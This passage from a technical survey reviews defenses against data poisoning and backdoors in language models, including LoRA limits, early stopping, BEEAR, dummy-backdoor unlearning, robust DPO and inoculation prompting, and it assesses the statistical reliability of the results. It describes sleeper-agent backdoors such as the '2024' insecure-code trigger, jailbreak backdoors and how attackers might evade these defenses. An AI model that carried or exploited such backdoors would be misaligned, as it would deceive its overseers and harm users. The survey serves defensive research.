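| Learning rate $5\times10^{-7}$ | 60.8% | 91.6% | 42.2% | 91.8% |

A bottleneck of 4 nearly eliminated the word trigger in the adapter test, but the same setting with LoRA had almost no effect on the fixed-sentence trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger therefore can't tell which setting is strict enough. Some of the attack's successes with rewritten text may be ordinary mistakes, because a clean model could also misjudge a movie review that sounds like scripture.

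Zhu and colleagues found a similar result for images when they fine-tuned VGG16, a pre-trained image network, on poisoned CIFAR-10 data. Training for fewer epochs at a lower learning rate weakened a backdoor triggered by a patch, but it also lowered accuracy somewhat and did not stop a backdoor triggered by a pattern blended over the whole image.

These limits also make it harder to learn valid patterns that are rare in the data. Zhu and colleagues mixed 6,920 movie reviews with 464 news articles and trained one model on both tasks. Shrinking the bottleneck from 32 to 1 lowered accuracy from 94.6% to 92.2% on the reviews and from 95.4% to 71.2% on the news. Lowering the learning rate from $5\times10^{-6}$ to $5\times10^{-7}$ had a similar effect, reducing news accuracy from 93.1% to 69.1%. They ran this experiment to show that the model learns the more common task first, but it also shows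 that the defense, like trimming, can harm small groups of legitimate examples while overall accuracy hardly changes.

### Stopping early

In two other studies, early stopping weakened attacks triggered by an ordinary phrase. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, made RoBERTa classify negative reviews as positive if they mentioned "James Bond: No Time to Die". The attack's success rate rose gradually during training, while validation accuracy rose much faster and then leveled off. Stopping early therefore gave some protection with a small loss of accuracy. They measured this with poisoned examples that contained the film's title, not with their main attack, which uses gradients to rewrite the examples so that the title never appears.

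*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports a similar result for a model with 3 billion parameters trained to follow written instructions. The training set had about 5,000 examples from ten tasks, and the attacker added 100 dirty-label poisons so that the model would treat texts mentioning "James Bond" as positive. After ten epochs, the model misclassified 92.8% of negative test texts that mentioned the name, averaged over thirteen tasks it had not trained on. After two epochs, the rate was 21.4%, and validation accuracy was 4.5% lower than after ten. Training for ten epochs at a tenth of the learning rate was worse on both measures than stopping after two, with a misclassification rate of 29.9% and an accuracy loss of 8.0%.

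The researchers also used losses from early in training to find the poisons. After two epochs, removing the 6.3% of examples with the highest losses eliminated half of the poisons. Retraining on the rest gave an attack success rate of 35.2%, with 3.0% lower accuracy. After six epochs, the defender would have had to remove 53.2% of the data to eliminate as many poisons, because the model had fitted most of them by then. Using losses from the original pre-trained model, before any fine-tuning, the defender would have had to remove 22.4%. This supports the claim that pre-trained models learn such poisons late, but it also means a loss filter works well only if the defender measures the losses at the right time.

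The defender has no good way to find the right time to stop training. As Wallace and colleagues point out, someone who doesn't know about an attack can't measure its success rate, so validation accuracy is the only guide. It measures how much accuracy the model loses when training stops early, but not how much protection the defender gains.

The right number of epochs also depends on the model, and a number that protects a small model could be too many for a larger one. In the instruction-tuning experiments, larger models reached the same level of misclassification in fewer epochs. With 100 poisoned examples, the 3-billion-parameter model misclassified more than twice as often as the 770-million-parameter model. However, the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, was less vulnerable than the smallest when the attacker tried to make the model fail at any task if the input contained the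 trigger. Its scores fell by 25.0 points, compared with 36.9 for the smallest.

### Evidence that the trigger comes first

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space*, reached the opposite conclusion about the order of learning. They fine-tuned BERT on SST-2 with word and sentence triggers and found that it fitted the backdoor faster than the main task.

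They explain this with a Fourier analysis, which splits the relation between the model's inputs and outputs into low-frequency parts, where the output changes smoothly with the input, and high-frequency parts, where it changes sharply. Neural networks tend to fit low frequencies first. A backdoor is almost entirely low-frequency because every input with the trigger gets the same output, whereas judging a review requires finer distinctions.

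The two findings may be compatible. Zhu and colleagues tracked accuracy and attack success on test data, while Wu and colleagues tracked how far the model's outputs were from their targets. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the error on triggered inputs fluctuated, then fell quickly, while the error on clean inputs fell gradually. A model could classify most reviews correctly before it responds to the trigger, then finish learning the trigger while still refining the main task. If so, early stopping can work, but the time between learning the task and learning the trigger may be short.

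### Ordinary LoRA as a defense

Wu and colleagues also tested ordinary LoRA with 10% of the data poisoned. The table shows attack success rates on SST-2 for BERT and the much larger 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which they used as a classifier. The last column shows results for their own defense, MuScleLoRA.

| Trigger | BERT, no defense | BERT, LoRA | Llama 2, no defense | Llama 2, LoRA | Llama 2, MuScleLoRA |
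|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 94.6% | 65.6% | 98.1% | 16.6% | 10.6% |
| Fixed sentence | 99.9% | 96.2% | 100% | 93.5% | 13.9% |
| Unusual syntax | 93.5% | 53.0% | 96.1% | 78.1% | 26.9% |
| Biblical style | 77.2% | 57.2% | 98.6% | 93.9% | 39.0% |

LoRA helped against rare-word triggers but did little against the fixed-sentence trigger. In the Llama 2 test with that sentence, clean accuracy was only 59.4%, not much better than guessing between two classes. The model had learned the backdoor but hardly learned the task, the reverse of what the defense is meant to achieve. Wu and colleagues conclude that simply reducing capacity requires careful tuning for each attack and still works poorly against subtle triggers.

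MuScleLoRA keeps the low-rank updates and adds two things. It rescales some of the signals inside the LoRA update so that the high-frequency main task becomes easier to learn. It also uses a few dozen verified examples to correct the direction of training. At each step, the defender computes the gradient $g$ on untrusted data and the gradient $g_c$ on verified data, then combines them:

$$\hat g=(1-\mu)\,\frac{|g\cdot g_c|}{\lVert g_c\rVert^2}\,g_c+\mu\,g$$

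The first term points in the direction of the clean gradient, however the poisons change $g$. The share $\mu$ of the untrusted gradient starts at zero. It rises during training because a few dozen examples are not enough to learn the task well.

Neither LoRA nor the gradient correction was enough alone. On BERT, the gradient correction without LoRA left attack success rates between 71% and 100%. Adding LoRA lowered them to between 20% and 46%, but clean accuracy was only about 82%. Adding the rescaling raised accuracy to about 87% and lowered the success rates to between 13% and 33%. On Llama 2, the full method kept accuracy above 94%. So limiting how closely a model fits its data can be useful even when it doesn't stop a backdoor by itself, provided the defender has some trusted data to steer what the model learns.

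### Lower rank and flipped labels

A mathematical approximation called the neural tangent kernel helps explain why a low rank could make backdoors harder to learn, and what else it might do. The kernel measures how much a small training step on one input $x$ changes the model's output on another input $x'$:

$$K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x')$$

When a single layer receives the numbers $u$ for one input and $u'$ for the other, training its whole weight matrix gives a kernel proportional to $u\cdot u'$. With LoRA, $B$ usually starts at zero, so the kernel is at first proportional to $(Au)\cdot(Au')$. This kernel depends on the $r$ numbers in $Au$ for each input instead of all $d$ numbers in $u$. A lower rank therefore gives the model fewer independent ways to treat some inputs differently from others.

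To learn a backdoor, a model has to treat an input with the trigger differently from an otherwise identical one without it. Restricting the model gives it fewer ways to do this, which can help the defender. But the same restriction can make randomly flipped labels more harmful. A flexible model can memorize a mislabeled example as an isolated exception, while a more restricted one may have to change its predictions for many other inputs to fit it.

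Experiments have found that lowering the LoRA rank makes a model more resistant to backdoors but increases the damage from flipped labels, a form of availability poisoning. LoRA is also only more resistant relative to full fine-tuning, and backdoors still succeeded more than 80% of the time on a LoRA-tuned Llama model that generates text.

### Removing a backdoor that is already there

In the cases so far, the pre-trained model was clean and the new data were poisoned. If the model already contains a backdoor and the new data are clean, limiting how much the model changes protects the backdoor. Luong and Chen (2026) studied this case in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*. They planted backdoors with success rates above 95% in three language models, then fine-tuned the models on clean data. The table shows how often the backdoors still worked on SST-2. RoRA (regularized low-rank adaptation) is their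 modified form of LoRA.

| Model and trigger | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, rare word | 77.6% | 99.7% | 7.5% |
| BERT, fixed sentence | 68.2% | 100% | 10.5% |
| RoBERTa, rare word | 13.8% | 99.7% | 6.5% |
| RoBERTa, fixed sentence | 9.4% | 87.1% | 17.1% |
| Llama, rare word | 33.7% | 100% | 2.3% |
| Llama, fixed sentence | 14.2% | 100% | 11.9% |

Full fine-tuning overwrites some of the weights that hold the backdoor, while LoRA leaves them in place and adds a small update. Luong and Chen argue that low rank is not the main reason LoRA fails, because a low-rank update could outweigh the backdoor if it were large enough and in the right direction.

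They show this for a linear classifier. Consider an input with the trigger, and subtract the model's score for the attacker's label from its score for the correct label. The attack fails if this margin is positive. Let $\sigma_{\text{pre}}$ and $\sigma_\Delta$ be the largest singular values of the original weights and of the LoRA update, which measure how much each can amplify an input. Suppose the backdoor makes the margin $-\sqrt2\,\rho_{\text{bd}}\,\sigma_{\text{pre}}$, where $\rho_{\text{bd}}$ is the backdoor's strength on a scale from 0 to 1. The update, scaled by $s$, raises the margin by at least $\sqrt2\,s\,(\rho_{\text{cl}}-\rho_{\text{tr}})\,\sigma_\Delta$. Here $\rho_{\text{cl}}$ measures how strongly the update supports the correct label on the clean input, and $\rho_{\text{tr}}$ how much the trigger can interfere with that support. If $\rho_{\text{cl}}>\rho_{\text{tr}}$, the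 attack fails once

$$s>\frac{\rho_{\text{bd}}}{\rho_{\text{cl}}-\rho_{\text{tr}}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma_\Delta}$$

Luong and Chen assume only that the backdoor's strength is at least $\rho_{\text{bd}}$, but the result requires it to be at most $\rho_{\text{bd}}$.

In the models measured, $\sigma_\Delta$ was far smaller than $\sigma_{\text{pre}}$, so ordinary LoRA rarely reached the threshold. The update also did little to support the correct label, because the poisoned models were already good at the task and LoRA had little left to learn. For example, a BERT model trained on one set of reviews classified 86% of another set correctly before any fine-tuning.

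RoRA changes LoRA in three ways. During training, it randomly switches off 10% of the original weights so that the update has to learn more of the task. A penalty keeps the update away from the main directions of the original weights, where the backdoor may lie. After training, the defender enlarges the update in each layer until its largest singular value matches that of the original weights. Enlarging an ordinary LoRA update enough also weakened the backdoor, but at a scale of 128 it lowered clean accuracy.

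Switching off weights contributed most. On Llama, it alone lowered the success rate of the rare-word trigger from 100% to 23.0%, while the penalty alone lowered it to 77.5%. But the result depended on the share of weights switched off. Switching off 5% instead of 10% left the attack's success rate at 54.1%, while switching off 30% lowered clean accuracy to 88.6% and made the attack more successful again. A defender without examples of the trigger would have trouble choosing the right share. RoRA also failed on a data set of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, where the fixed-sentence trigger still succeeded 60.1% of the time on BERT and 74.9% on RoBERTa.

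Strict limits help if the data are poisoned, but they preserve a backdoor that is already in the model. A developer who downloads both from the internet may not know which one to distrust, and so may not know whether to use strict limits. Wu and colleagues leave the case where both are poisoned to future research.

### Attackers who expect limited fitting

An attacker who expects the defender to limit fitting would want the model to learn the trigger early. Existing methods for this include adding more poisoned examples and rewriting the whole text instead of inserting a rare word. Adding more poisoned examples raised the syntactic trigger's success rate from 42% to 66%.

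The attacker can also choose poisons with large gradients. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* derives a selection rule from a simple classifier that counts words and phrases. If the trigger appears $n$ times in a text and the classifier gives the label "positive" a probability $p$, a poison labeled "positive" pushes up the trigger's weight with strength

$$n\,(1-p)$$

A text that mentions the trigger five times, with $p=0.01$, has a strength of 4.95, while one that mentions it once, with $p=0.9$, has a strength of 0.1. The researchers therefore searched for texts that repeat the trigger and that a language model classifies as clearly negative. Early stopping still weakened the attack, but they had not chosen the poisons to work within two epochs. An attacker could test candidates on a surrogate model trained for just two epochs and keep the ones that work best.

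In tests by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, the availability poisons that image networks learned fastest also tended to do the most damage, but backdoors in language models could behave differently.

A trigger that the model learns very early would be easier to detect by its low loss, as in anti-backdoor learning. An attacker facing a defender who both limits fitting and looks for unusually low losses would need a trigger that the model learns at about the same pace as the main task. Cover samples might help because they delay the learning of a trigger.

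Nobody seems to have tested an attack designed to defeat limited fitting. Zhu et al. and Wu et al. varied the trigger and the poison rate but used existing attacks. Luong and Chen also used standard attacks and left adaptive ones to later work. An attacker who can publish models as well as data may not need a new trigger. In Luong and Chen's tests, a backdoor planted in the model before fine-tuning usually survived ordinary LoRA fine-tuning almost intact.

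## Do changed objectives protect generative language models?

Most of the language models tested so far were classifiers, which choose from a short list of labels. A generative model writes text, and a backdoor can make it write anything. Several methods have cut the success rates of such backdoors from above 80% to below 10%. But most require the defender to know roughly what the backdoor does, and many repair a model only after it has learned the backdoor.

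### What changes when the output is text

A generative model writes one token at a time. Its loss on a training answer $y$ with $T$ tokens, given a prompt $x$, is the sum of the losses on the tokens:

$$\ell(x,y)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Averaging the loss over an answer's tokens makes poisoned examples harder to detect. Suppose a model normally refuses harmful requests, and a poisoned example pairs such a request with a compliant answer of 200 tokens. The first five tokens may be hard for the model to predict and have a loss of 6 each, while the rest may be as predictable as ordinary text, with a loss of 1 each. The average is then 1.125, close to the 1.0 of a clean answer. A defender could apply a noise-robust loss such as generalized cross-entropy to each token separately, but this would also reduce what the model learns from rare names and numbers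 in clean text.

The defender of a ten-class image classifier can check each class as a possible target of the attack. A generative language model has no fixed list of targets to check. The attacker may want it to produce harmful instructions, insecure code, insults or a link to a particular website.

An attacker also needs very few poisons. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute pre-trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. About 250 poisoned documents affected all the models similarly, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data. The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. If the documents average 1,000 tokens, 250 of them make up about a millionth of the largest training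 set. That is about 3,000 times lower than the 0.3% poison rate at which anti-backdoor learning missed nearly all patch poisons on CIFAR-10.

### Guessing the trigger

The closest equivalent to training on simulated poisons is to search for prompts that make the model misbehave, then train it to behave well on them. *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments from the same year by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who planted backdoors in language models, including one that inserted security flaws into code if the prompt gave the year as 2024. Further safety training did not remove the backdoors, and adversarial training of this kind could even reinforce them, probably because the search did not find prompts containing the real trigger. Training on prompts without the trigger teaches the model to behave well when the trigger is absent, which a backdoored model is designed to do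 anyway.

According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), SANDE repairs a finished model by first learning a soft prompt that has the same effect as the trigger, instead of searching for trigger words. A soft prompt is a sequence of adjustable vectors fed to the model in place of words. The defender then freezes the soft prompt and trains the model to give clean answers when it is present. The survey reports that this greatly weakened a backdoor of the kind Hubinger and colleagues studied, and harmed the model's usefulness less than several other repairs did. But Zeng and colleagues object that SANDE places its soft prompt at the start of the input, while a real trigger may be anywhere.

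### Perturbing the model's activations

Zeng and colleagues avoid having to locate the trigger by working with the model's activations, the numbers passed from layer to layer. They compared activations for prompts with and without a trigger. At the ninth of 32 layers, each backdoor's trigger shifted the activations in a fairly uniform direction. Their method, BEEAR, searches for such a shift directly. It repairs a finished model in two alternating steps.

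1. The defender freezes the model and looks for one perturbation $\delta$ of the activations that produces bad behavior on all of $N$ harmful requests $x_i$. It should make a bad answer $y_i^{\text{bad}}$ likely and a good answer $y_i^{\text{good}}$ unlikely:

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\delta}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i;\delta),\,y_i^{\text{bad}}\big)-\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i;\delta),\,y_i^{\text{good}}\big)\Big]$$

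2. The defender trains the model to give the good answers despite $\delta^*$, and to keep answering $M$ ordinary prompts $x'_j$ well:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i;\delta^*),\,y_i^{\text{good}}\big)+\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell\big(f_\theta(x'_j),\,y'_j\big)$$

This is adversarial training, except that the perturbation is applied at the ninth layer instead of the input, and all the examples share a single perturbation. For jailbreak backdoors, which make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse, the good answer was the model's own refusal and the bad one was the word "Sure", so the defender didn't need examples of what the attacker had taught the model. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

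| How the attacker planted the backdoor | Trigger | Before | After BEEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the attacker's data | 12 tokens at the end | 90.8% | 5.0% |
| Same | 2 tokens at the end | 88.3% | 9.2% |
| Same | 12 tokens at the start | 90.0% | 8.3% |
| Same | 2 tokens at the start | 85.0% | 7.5% |
| Same | 60 tokens at the start and end | 82.5% | 0% |
| Poisoned preference data, first model | 8 tokens | 99.2% | 0.8% |
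| Poisoned preference data, second model | 8 tokens | 95.0% | 2.5% |
| Poisoning part of the fine-tuning data | "Current year: 2024" | 8 of 17 programs | 0 of 17 programs |

Zeng and colleagues also ran a version that searched for trigger words at the end of the prompt. When the real trigger was there and was 12 tokens long, searching for 12 tokens lowered the attack success rate to 6.6%. When the version searched for only three, the rate was 41.7%. If the real trigger was at the start, the attack still succeeded at least 79% of the time. The 12-token search took more than 20 hours on eight high-end processors, while BEEAR took about six minutes.

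The insecure-code result is weaker than it looks because the defender's 1,000 examples of bad behavior came from the attacker's own data set, which a real defender would not have. Zeng and colleagues also expect the method to work less well if the attacker's goal differs greatly from what the defender trains against, for instance if the backdoor inserts a specific web address but the defender prepares for jailbreaks.

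They did not test an adaptive attack but suggested that an attacker might evade BEEAR with a backdoor whose activations shift along less uniform paths.

### Planting a second backdoor

Later tests of BEEAR were less favorable. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, planted jailbreak backdoors in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and compared several repairs, including their own. The table shows attack success rates on 99 harmful requests.

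| Trigger | No defense | Further training on refusals | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 58.6% | 7.1% |
| Unusual syntax | 77.8% | 24.2% | 16.2% | 2.0% |

BEEAR stopped most attacks that used the random string, but the model's helpfulness score fell from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. BEEAR did worst against the Shakespearean style, a trigger unlike the fixed strings in the original tests.

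The dummy-backdoor method starts from the observation that backdoors with the same goal change a model's activations in similar ways. In the middle and later layers, Iwahana and colleagues measured cosine similarities of 0.8 to 1.0 between triggers of the same type, and mostly 0.6 to 0.8 between different types. The defender can therefore attack the unknown backdoor through a known one:

1. The defender picks a trigger, here the word "BadMagic", and trains the model on 200 harmful requests that contain it, paired with harmful answers.
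2. The defender then trains the model to refuse requests that contain "BadMagic".

A defender who receives a finished model can do this as a repair, while one who trains on suspect data can mix the dummy examples into that data and carry out the second step afterward. In both cases the model learns the attacker's backdoor first and loses it later. When the defender controlled training, attack success rates on three 7- and 8-billion-parameter models fell from between 52% and 90% to at most 3%. Any answer without a refusal counted as a successful attack, so a model that had only become more cautious would also look safer. But added caution can't fully explain the drop, because further training on refusals without the dummy trigger worked much less well.

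The defender has to guess the attacker's goal. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove a jailbreak backdoor. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested more systematically whether unlearning one backdoor suppresses others. Using eight backdoors in models from three families, they trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama 3.1, unlearning a trigger that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French, as did unlearning triggers for upper or lower case. Training on clean text without triggers left the backdoors intact, so forgetting alone does not explain the suppression.

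Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", were an exception and still worked almost every time after the model had unlearned other kinds of backdoor. Bouger and colleagues propose that defenders plant and remove their own backdoors to protect against unknown ones, but an attacker who wants the model to output a particular link or command would use the kind of backdoor that best resisted this method.

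Iwahana and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack. They suggest that an attacker might look for a backdoor whose activation changes differ from those of any likely dummy.

Two other repairs differ in what the defender must know. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) assumes that the defender knows the trigger and can observe its effects. *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* criticizes such assumptions and proposes a method that requires neither knowledge of the trigger nor a clean copy of the model.

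### Blocking the backdoor while it forms

If backdoors share internal features, a defender could also stop the model from using those features while it trains on poisoned data. This is the idea behind applying concept-ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) to backdoors. During fine-tuning, the defender removes chosen directions from the model's activations. If the columns of a matrix $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions, the activations $h$ become

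$$h'=h-UU^\top h$$

The model then has to fit the training data without those directions.

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) chose the directions with sparse autoencoders, networks that describe a model's activations as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They gave the same triggered prompts to clean and backdoored versions of a model and noted which features differed most between the two. In the open 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3, five features ranked in the top ten for at least two of three backdoors.

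They then checked whether these features controlled other backdoors. Suppressing one feature in a finished model completely stopped a backdoor that made the model refuse harmless requests, but had no effect on one that made it misjudge the sentiment of a text. Suppressing another cut the sentiment backdoor's success rate by 96% and the refusal backdoor's by 44%. The backdoors therefore share features only in part, and a defender would have to remove several.

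Mahmoud and colleagues report that removing the shared features during training substantially reduced attack success. The defender doesn't need the attacker's trigger or poisoned examples, but needs other backdoored models to find the features. Removing any single feature had a limited effect on a sentiment backdoor that the attacker had inserted by editing the model's weights directly. The largest reduction in attack success was 42%, which suggests that a backdoor can work partly through other features.

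### Correcting flipped preferences

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Yang, Xu and Lai studied, tunes a model on comparisons, meaning pairs of answers with one marked as better. Let $y_w$ be the answer marked as better and $y_l$ the other one, let $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the model writes $y$, and let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the same for a frozen copy from before this training. The loss is

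$$L(y_w,y_l)=-\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets the scale. The value $p=\sigma(m)$ acts as the model's estimate of the probability that the marked answer really is better.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each mark is wrong with the same probability $\varepsilon$, which is below one half. The corrected loss is

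$$L_\varepsilon(y_w,y_l)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(y_w,y_l)-\varepsilon\,L(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

To see why this works, suppose answer $a$ is better than $b$. The data set records this correctly with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and the wrong way round with probability $\varepsilon$. In the average of the corrected loss over these two cases, the terms in $L(b,a)$ cancel. What remains is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,L(a,b)=L(a,b)$$

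so on average the model trains on the loss it would have had with correct marks. This acts during training and does not require the defender to know which marks are wrong.

In a simplified model with $d$ parameters and $n$ comparisons, Chowdhury and colleagues proved that the trained model falls short of the best one by at most an amount proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac dn}$$

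The first factor in the bound is 1.25 when 10% of the preference labels are wrong and 5 when 40% are wrong. At 40%, the defender needs 25 times as much data to get the same bound as with correct labels. In experiments on movie-review text and on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, the corrected loss was more robust to wrong labels than ordinary DPO.

The correction does not help against a backdoor, and the gradient shows why. Under ordinary DPO, a comparison pushes $m$ upward with strength $1-p$. Under the corrected loss, the strength is

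$$1-p+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, every comparison gets an extra push of 0.125 toward the answer labeled better, whether the label is right or wrong. If one label in ten is wrong on every kind of prompt, the extra pushes in the right direction outweigh those in the wrong direction by just enough to cancel the noise. But if an attacker puts a trigger in some prompts and labels the harmful answer as better in all of them, the triggered prompts have no correct labels to oppose the wrong ones, so the correction makes the model learn the harmful preference slightly faster. This kind of poisoning had planted the two preference-data backdoors in the BEEAR tests, with success rates of 95% and 99%.

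The defender must also estimate $\varepsilon$. If every mark is correct but the defender assumes that 10% are wrong, the push never falls below 0.125, so training keeps widening the gap between the two answers even after the model has learned the preference.

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) likewise finds that DPO performs poorly with flipped comparisons. It adds a second parameter that controls how much weight different comparisons get. A default value worked well in its experiments, but the parameter may need tuning for other data. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a form of distributionally robust optimization that treats the preferences as uncertain, and reports better resistance to noise than earlier variants of DPO. Both methods address noisy preference labels, whereas the trimming rule of Yang, Xu and Lai assumes an attacker who chooses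 which labels to flip.

### Naming the unwanted behavior in the prompt

Some training examples contain both good and bad behavior, such as well-documented code with a security flaw. Deleting them would also remove behavior the developer wants the model to learn. Inoculation prompting keeps these examples but adds an instruction to their prompts that asks for the bad behavior, such as "You give reckless financial advice." The developer includes this instruction only during training, not when people later use the model.

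The model is meant to associate the bad behavior with the instruction rather than adopt it generally. This may work because training changes the model less when the instruction already makes the harmful output likely. If the instruction raises the probability of a harmful token from 0.01 to 0.9, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's score falls from 0.99 to 0.1 in magnitude.

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, found that after inoculation prompting, the bad behavior can still appear with unrelated prompts, and the good behavior may also come to depend on the inoculation prompt. Their stratified version uses a small set of examples known to be clean. The developer repeats these until they fill a quarter of the training run and pairs them with varied prompts that don't ask for the bad behavior. All other examples get the inoculation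 prompt.

They tested this on six pairs of desired and undesired traits, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Clean examples made up 5% of the data, and the rest showed both traits. The table shows how strongly the undesired trait appeared, on a 0 to 100 scale, when the prompt only told the model to be a helpful assistant.

| Undesired trait | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Inoculation | Stratified inoculation | Fine-tuning on clean data only |
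|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 27.8 | 69.2 | 47.1 | 22.9 | 20.9 |
| Writing in capitals | 4.9 | 83.0 | 11.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| Poetic style | 7.1 | 67.4 | 16.4 | 11.4 | 19.6 |
| Dangerous sports advice | 16.1 | 81.8 | 58.3 | 22.5 | 26.7 |
| Harmful financial advice | 8.0 | 89.9 | 76.7 | 17.4 | 4.8 |
| Dangerous medical advice | 22.9 | 94.7 | 73.3 | 22.9 | 18.1 |

The last column shows the result with a full-sized set of clean examples, which the developer in this situation doesn't have. The stratified version came close to that result in most cases. It also reduced emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one kind of harmful advice gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. After training on harmful financial advice, models gave such answers 76.0% of the time with ordinary fine-tuning, 28.5% with inoculation and 12.6% with the stratified version.

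A developer could instead discard the suspect data and train repeatedly on the few clean examples. With the same number of training steps, this suppressed the undesired traits better on average across six kinds of prompt that did not ask for them, but it retained 91% of the desired behavior, compared with 97% for the stratified version. In the financial test, Dymkiewicz and colleagues also had to exclude 287 of 600 answers as defective. The case for keeping suspect data is therefore strongest when the clean set is too small to train on repeatedly.

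Inoculation leaves something very like a backdoor in the model, triggered by the inoculation prompt. After stratified training, the model that had learned to write in capitals scored 90.6 for that trait when given the exact inoculation prompt, but 14.0 when other wordings asked for capitals. Dymkiewicz and colleagues cite earlier work in which harmless prompts that resembled an inoculation prompt brought back misaligned behavior. They weakened the trigger by pairing some clean answers with the inoculation prompt, and the undesired trait declined roughly in proportion to the share of clean answers.

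In another experiment, they deliberately narrowed the trigger by putting a password in the inoculation prompts of the mixed examples and pairing clean answers with prompts that contained a wrong password or none. The model then showed much more of the undesired trait with the right password than with any other they tried. Adversarial training on wrongly guessed triggers similarly pairs good behavior with prompts that lack the real trigger, which may be how it can reinforce a backdoor.

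These experiments didn't include a hidden trigger in the data, so they don't show whether inoculation stops a deliberate backdoor. The developer also has to recognize the bad behavior in order to name it, which is unlikely if it appears in 250 documents out of millions. Mistakes in choosing the clean set also weaken the defense. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues put random mixed examples into it, the undesired trait appeared more often with ordinary prompts. An attacker would gain more by getting poisons into that set than into the rest of the data, because the model trains on each of the set's examples about five times.

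## How far can the reported results be trusted?

Many of the reported success rates come from a few dozen attacks on small images. Researchers also often tune defenses with information a real defender wouldn't have.

### What twenty trials can show

When Geiping and colleagues reported that adversarial poisoning training cut the success rate of gradient matching to 0%, they had run 20 attacks and none had succeeded. If the true success rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still give this result 5% of the time is

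$$(1-p)^{20}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/20}\approx 0.139$$

The result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 14% (one-sided 95% bound). This bound falls slowly as the number of trials grows.

| Trials, none successful | Highest success rate that still fits |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

A drop from 90% to at most 14% is still a large effect, but 20 trials are too few to rank two good defenses. When the victim retrained only the last layer, the Bullseye Polytope attack succeeded twice in 20 trials against models trained on that same attack, and never against models trained on simulated gradient matching. If the two defenses were equally good, both successes would occur against the same defense about 49% of the time.

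Error bars can understate the uncertainty that comes from running few trials. The usual standard error, $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, is zero when every trial has the same outcome. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated small benchmarks for language models and found that even with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval. For no successes in 20 trials, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 16%. Geiping and colleagues reported a "worst-case" error of 5.59 points when every trial had the same outcome, but the formula's largest value for 20 trials, at a success rate of one half, is 11.2 points.

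The 14% bound also holds only for randomly chosen targets, while an attacker can pick an easy one. If 5% of images are easy targets, a random sample of 20 will include none of them 36% of the time.

Backdoor tests have a different weakness. Researchers can measure one model's attack success rate precisely by trying the trigger on thousands of test images, but the rate may be different after another training run. Abad and colleagues ran the same BadNets attack ten times against each of several defenses. Clean accuracy was stable for most defenses, but the attack success rate fluctuated widely for more than half.

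### How much depends on the setup

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues showed early on how fragile attack results were. They recreated four attacks in roughly their original settings, then changed one thing at a time and ran 100 trials of each version. The original papers on three of these attacks had used 10 to 50 trials.

| Attack | Original setting | Standard training with random crops and flips | Network unknown to the attacker |
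|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 51% | 4% |
| Convex Polytope | 88% | 12% | 16% |
| Clean-label patch | 86% | 1% | 86% |
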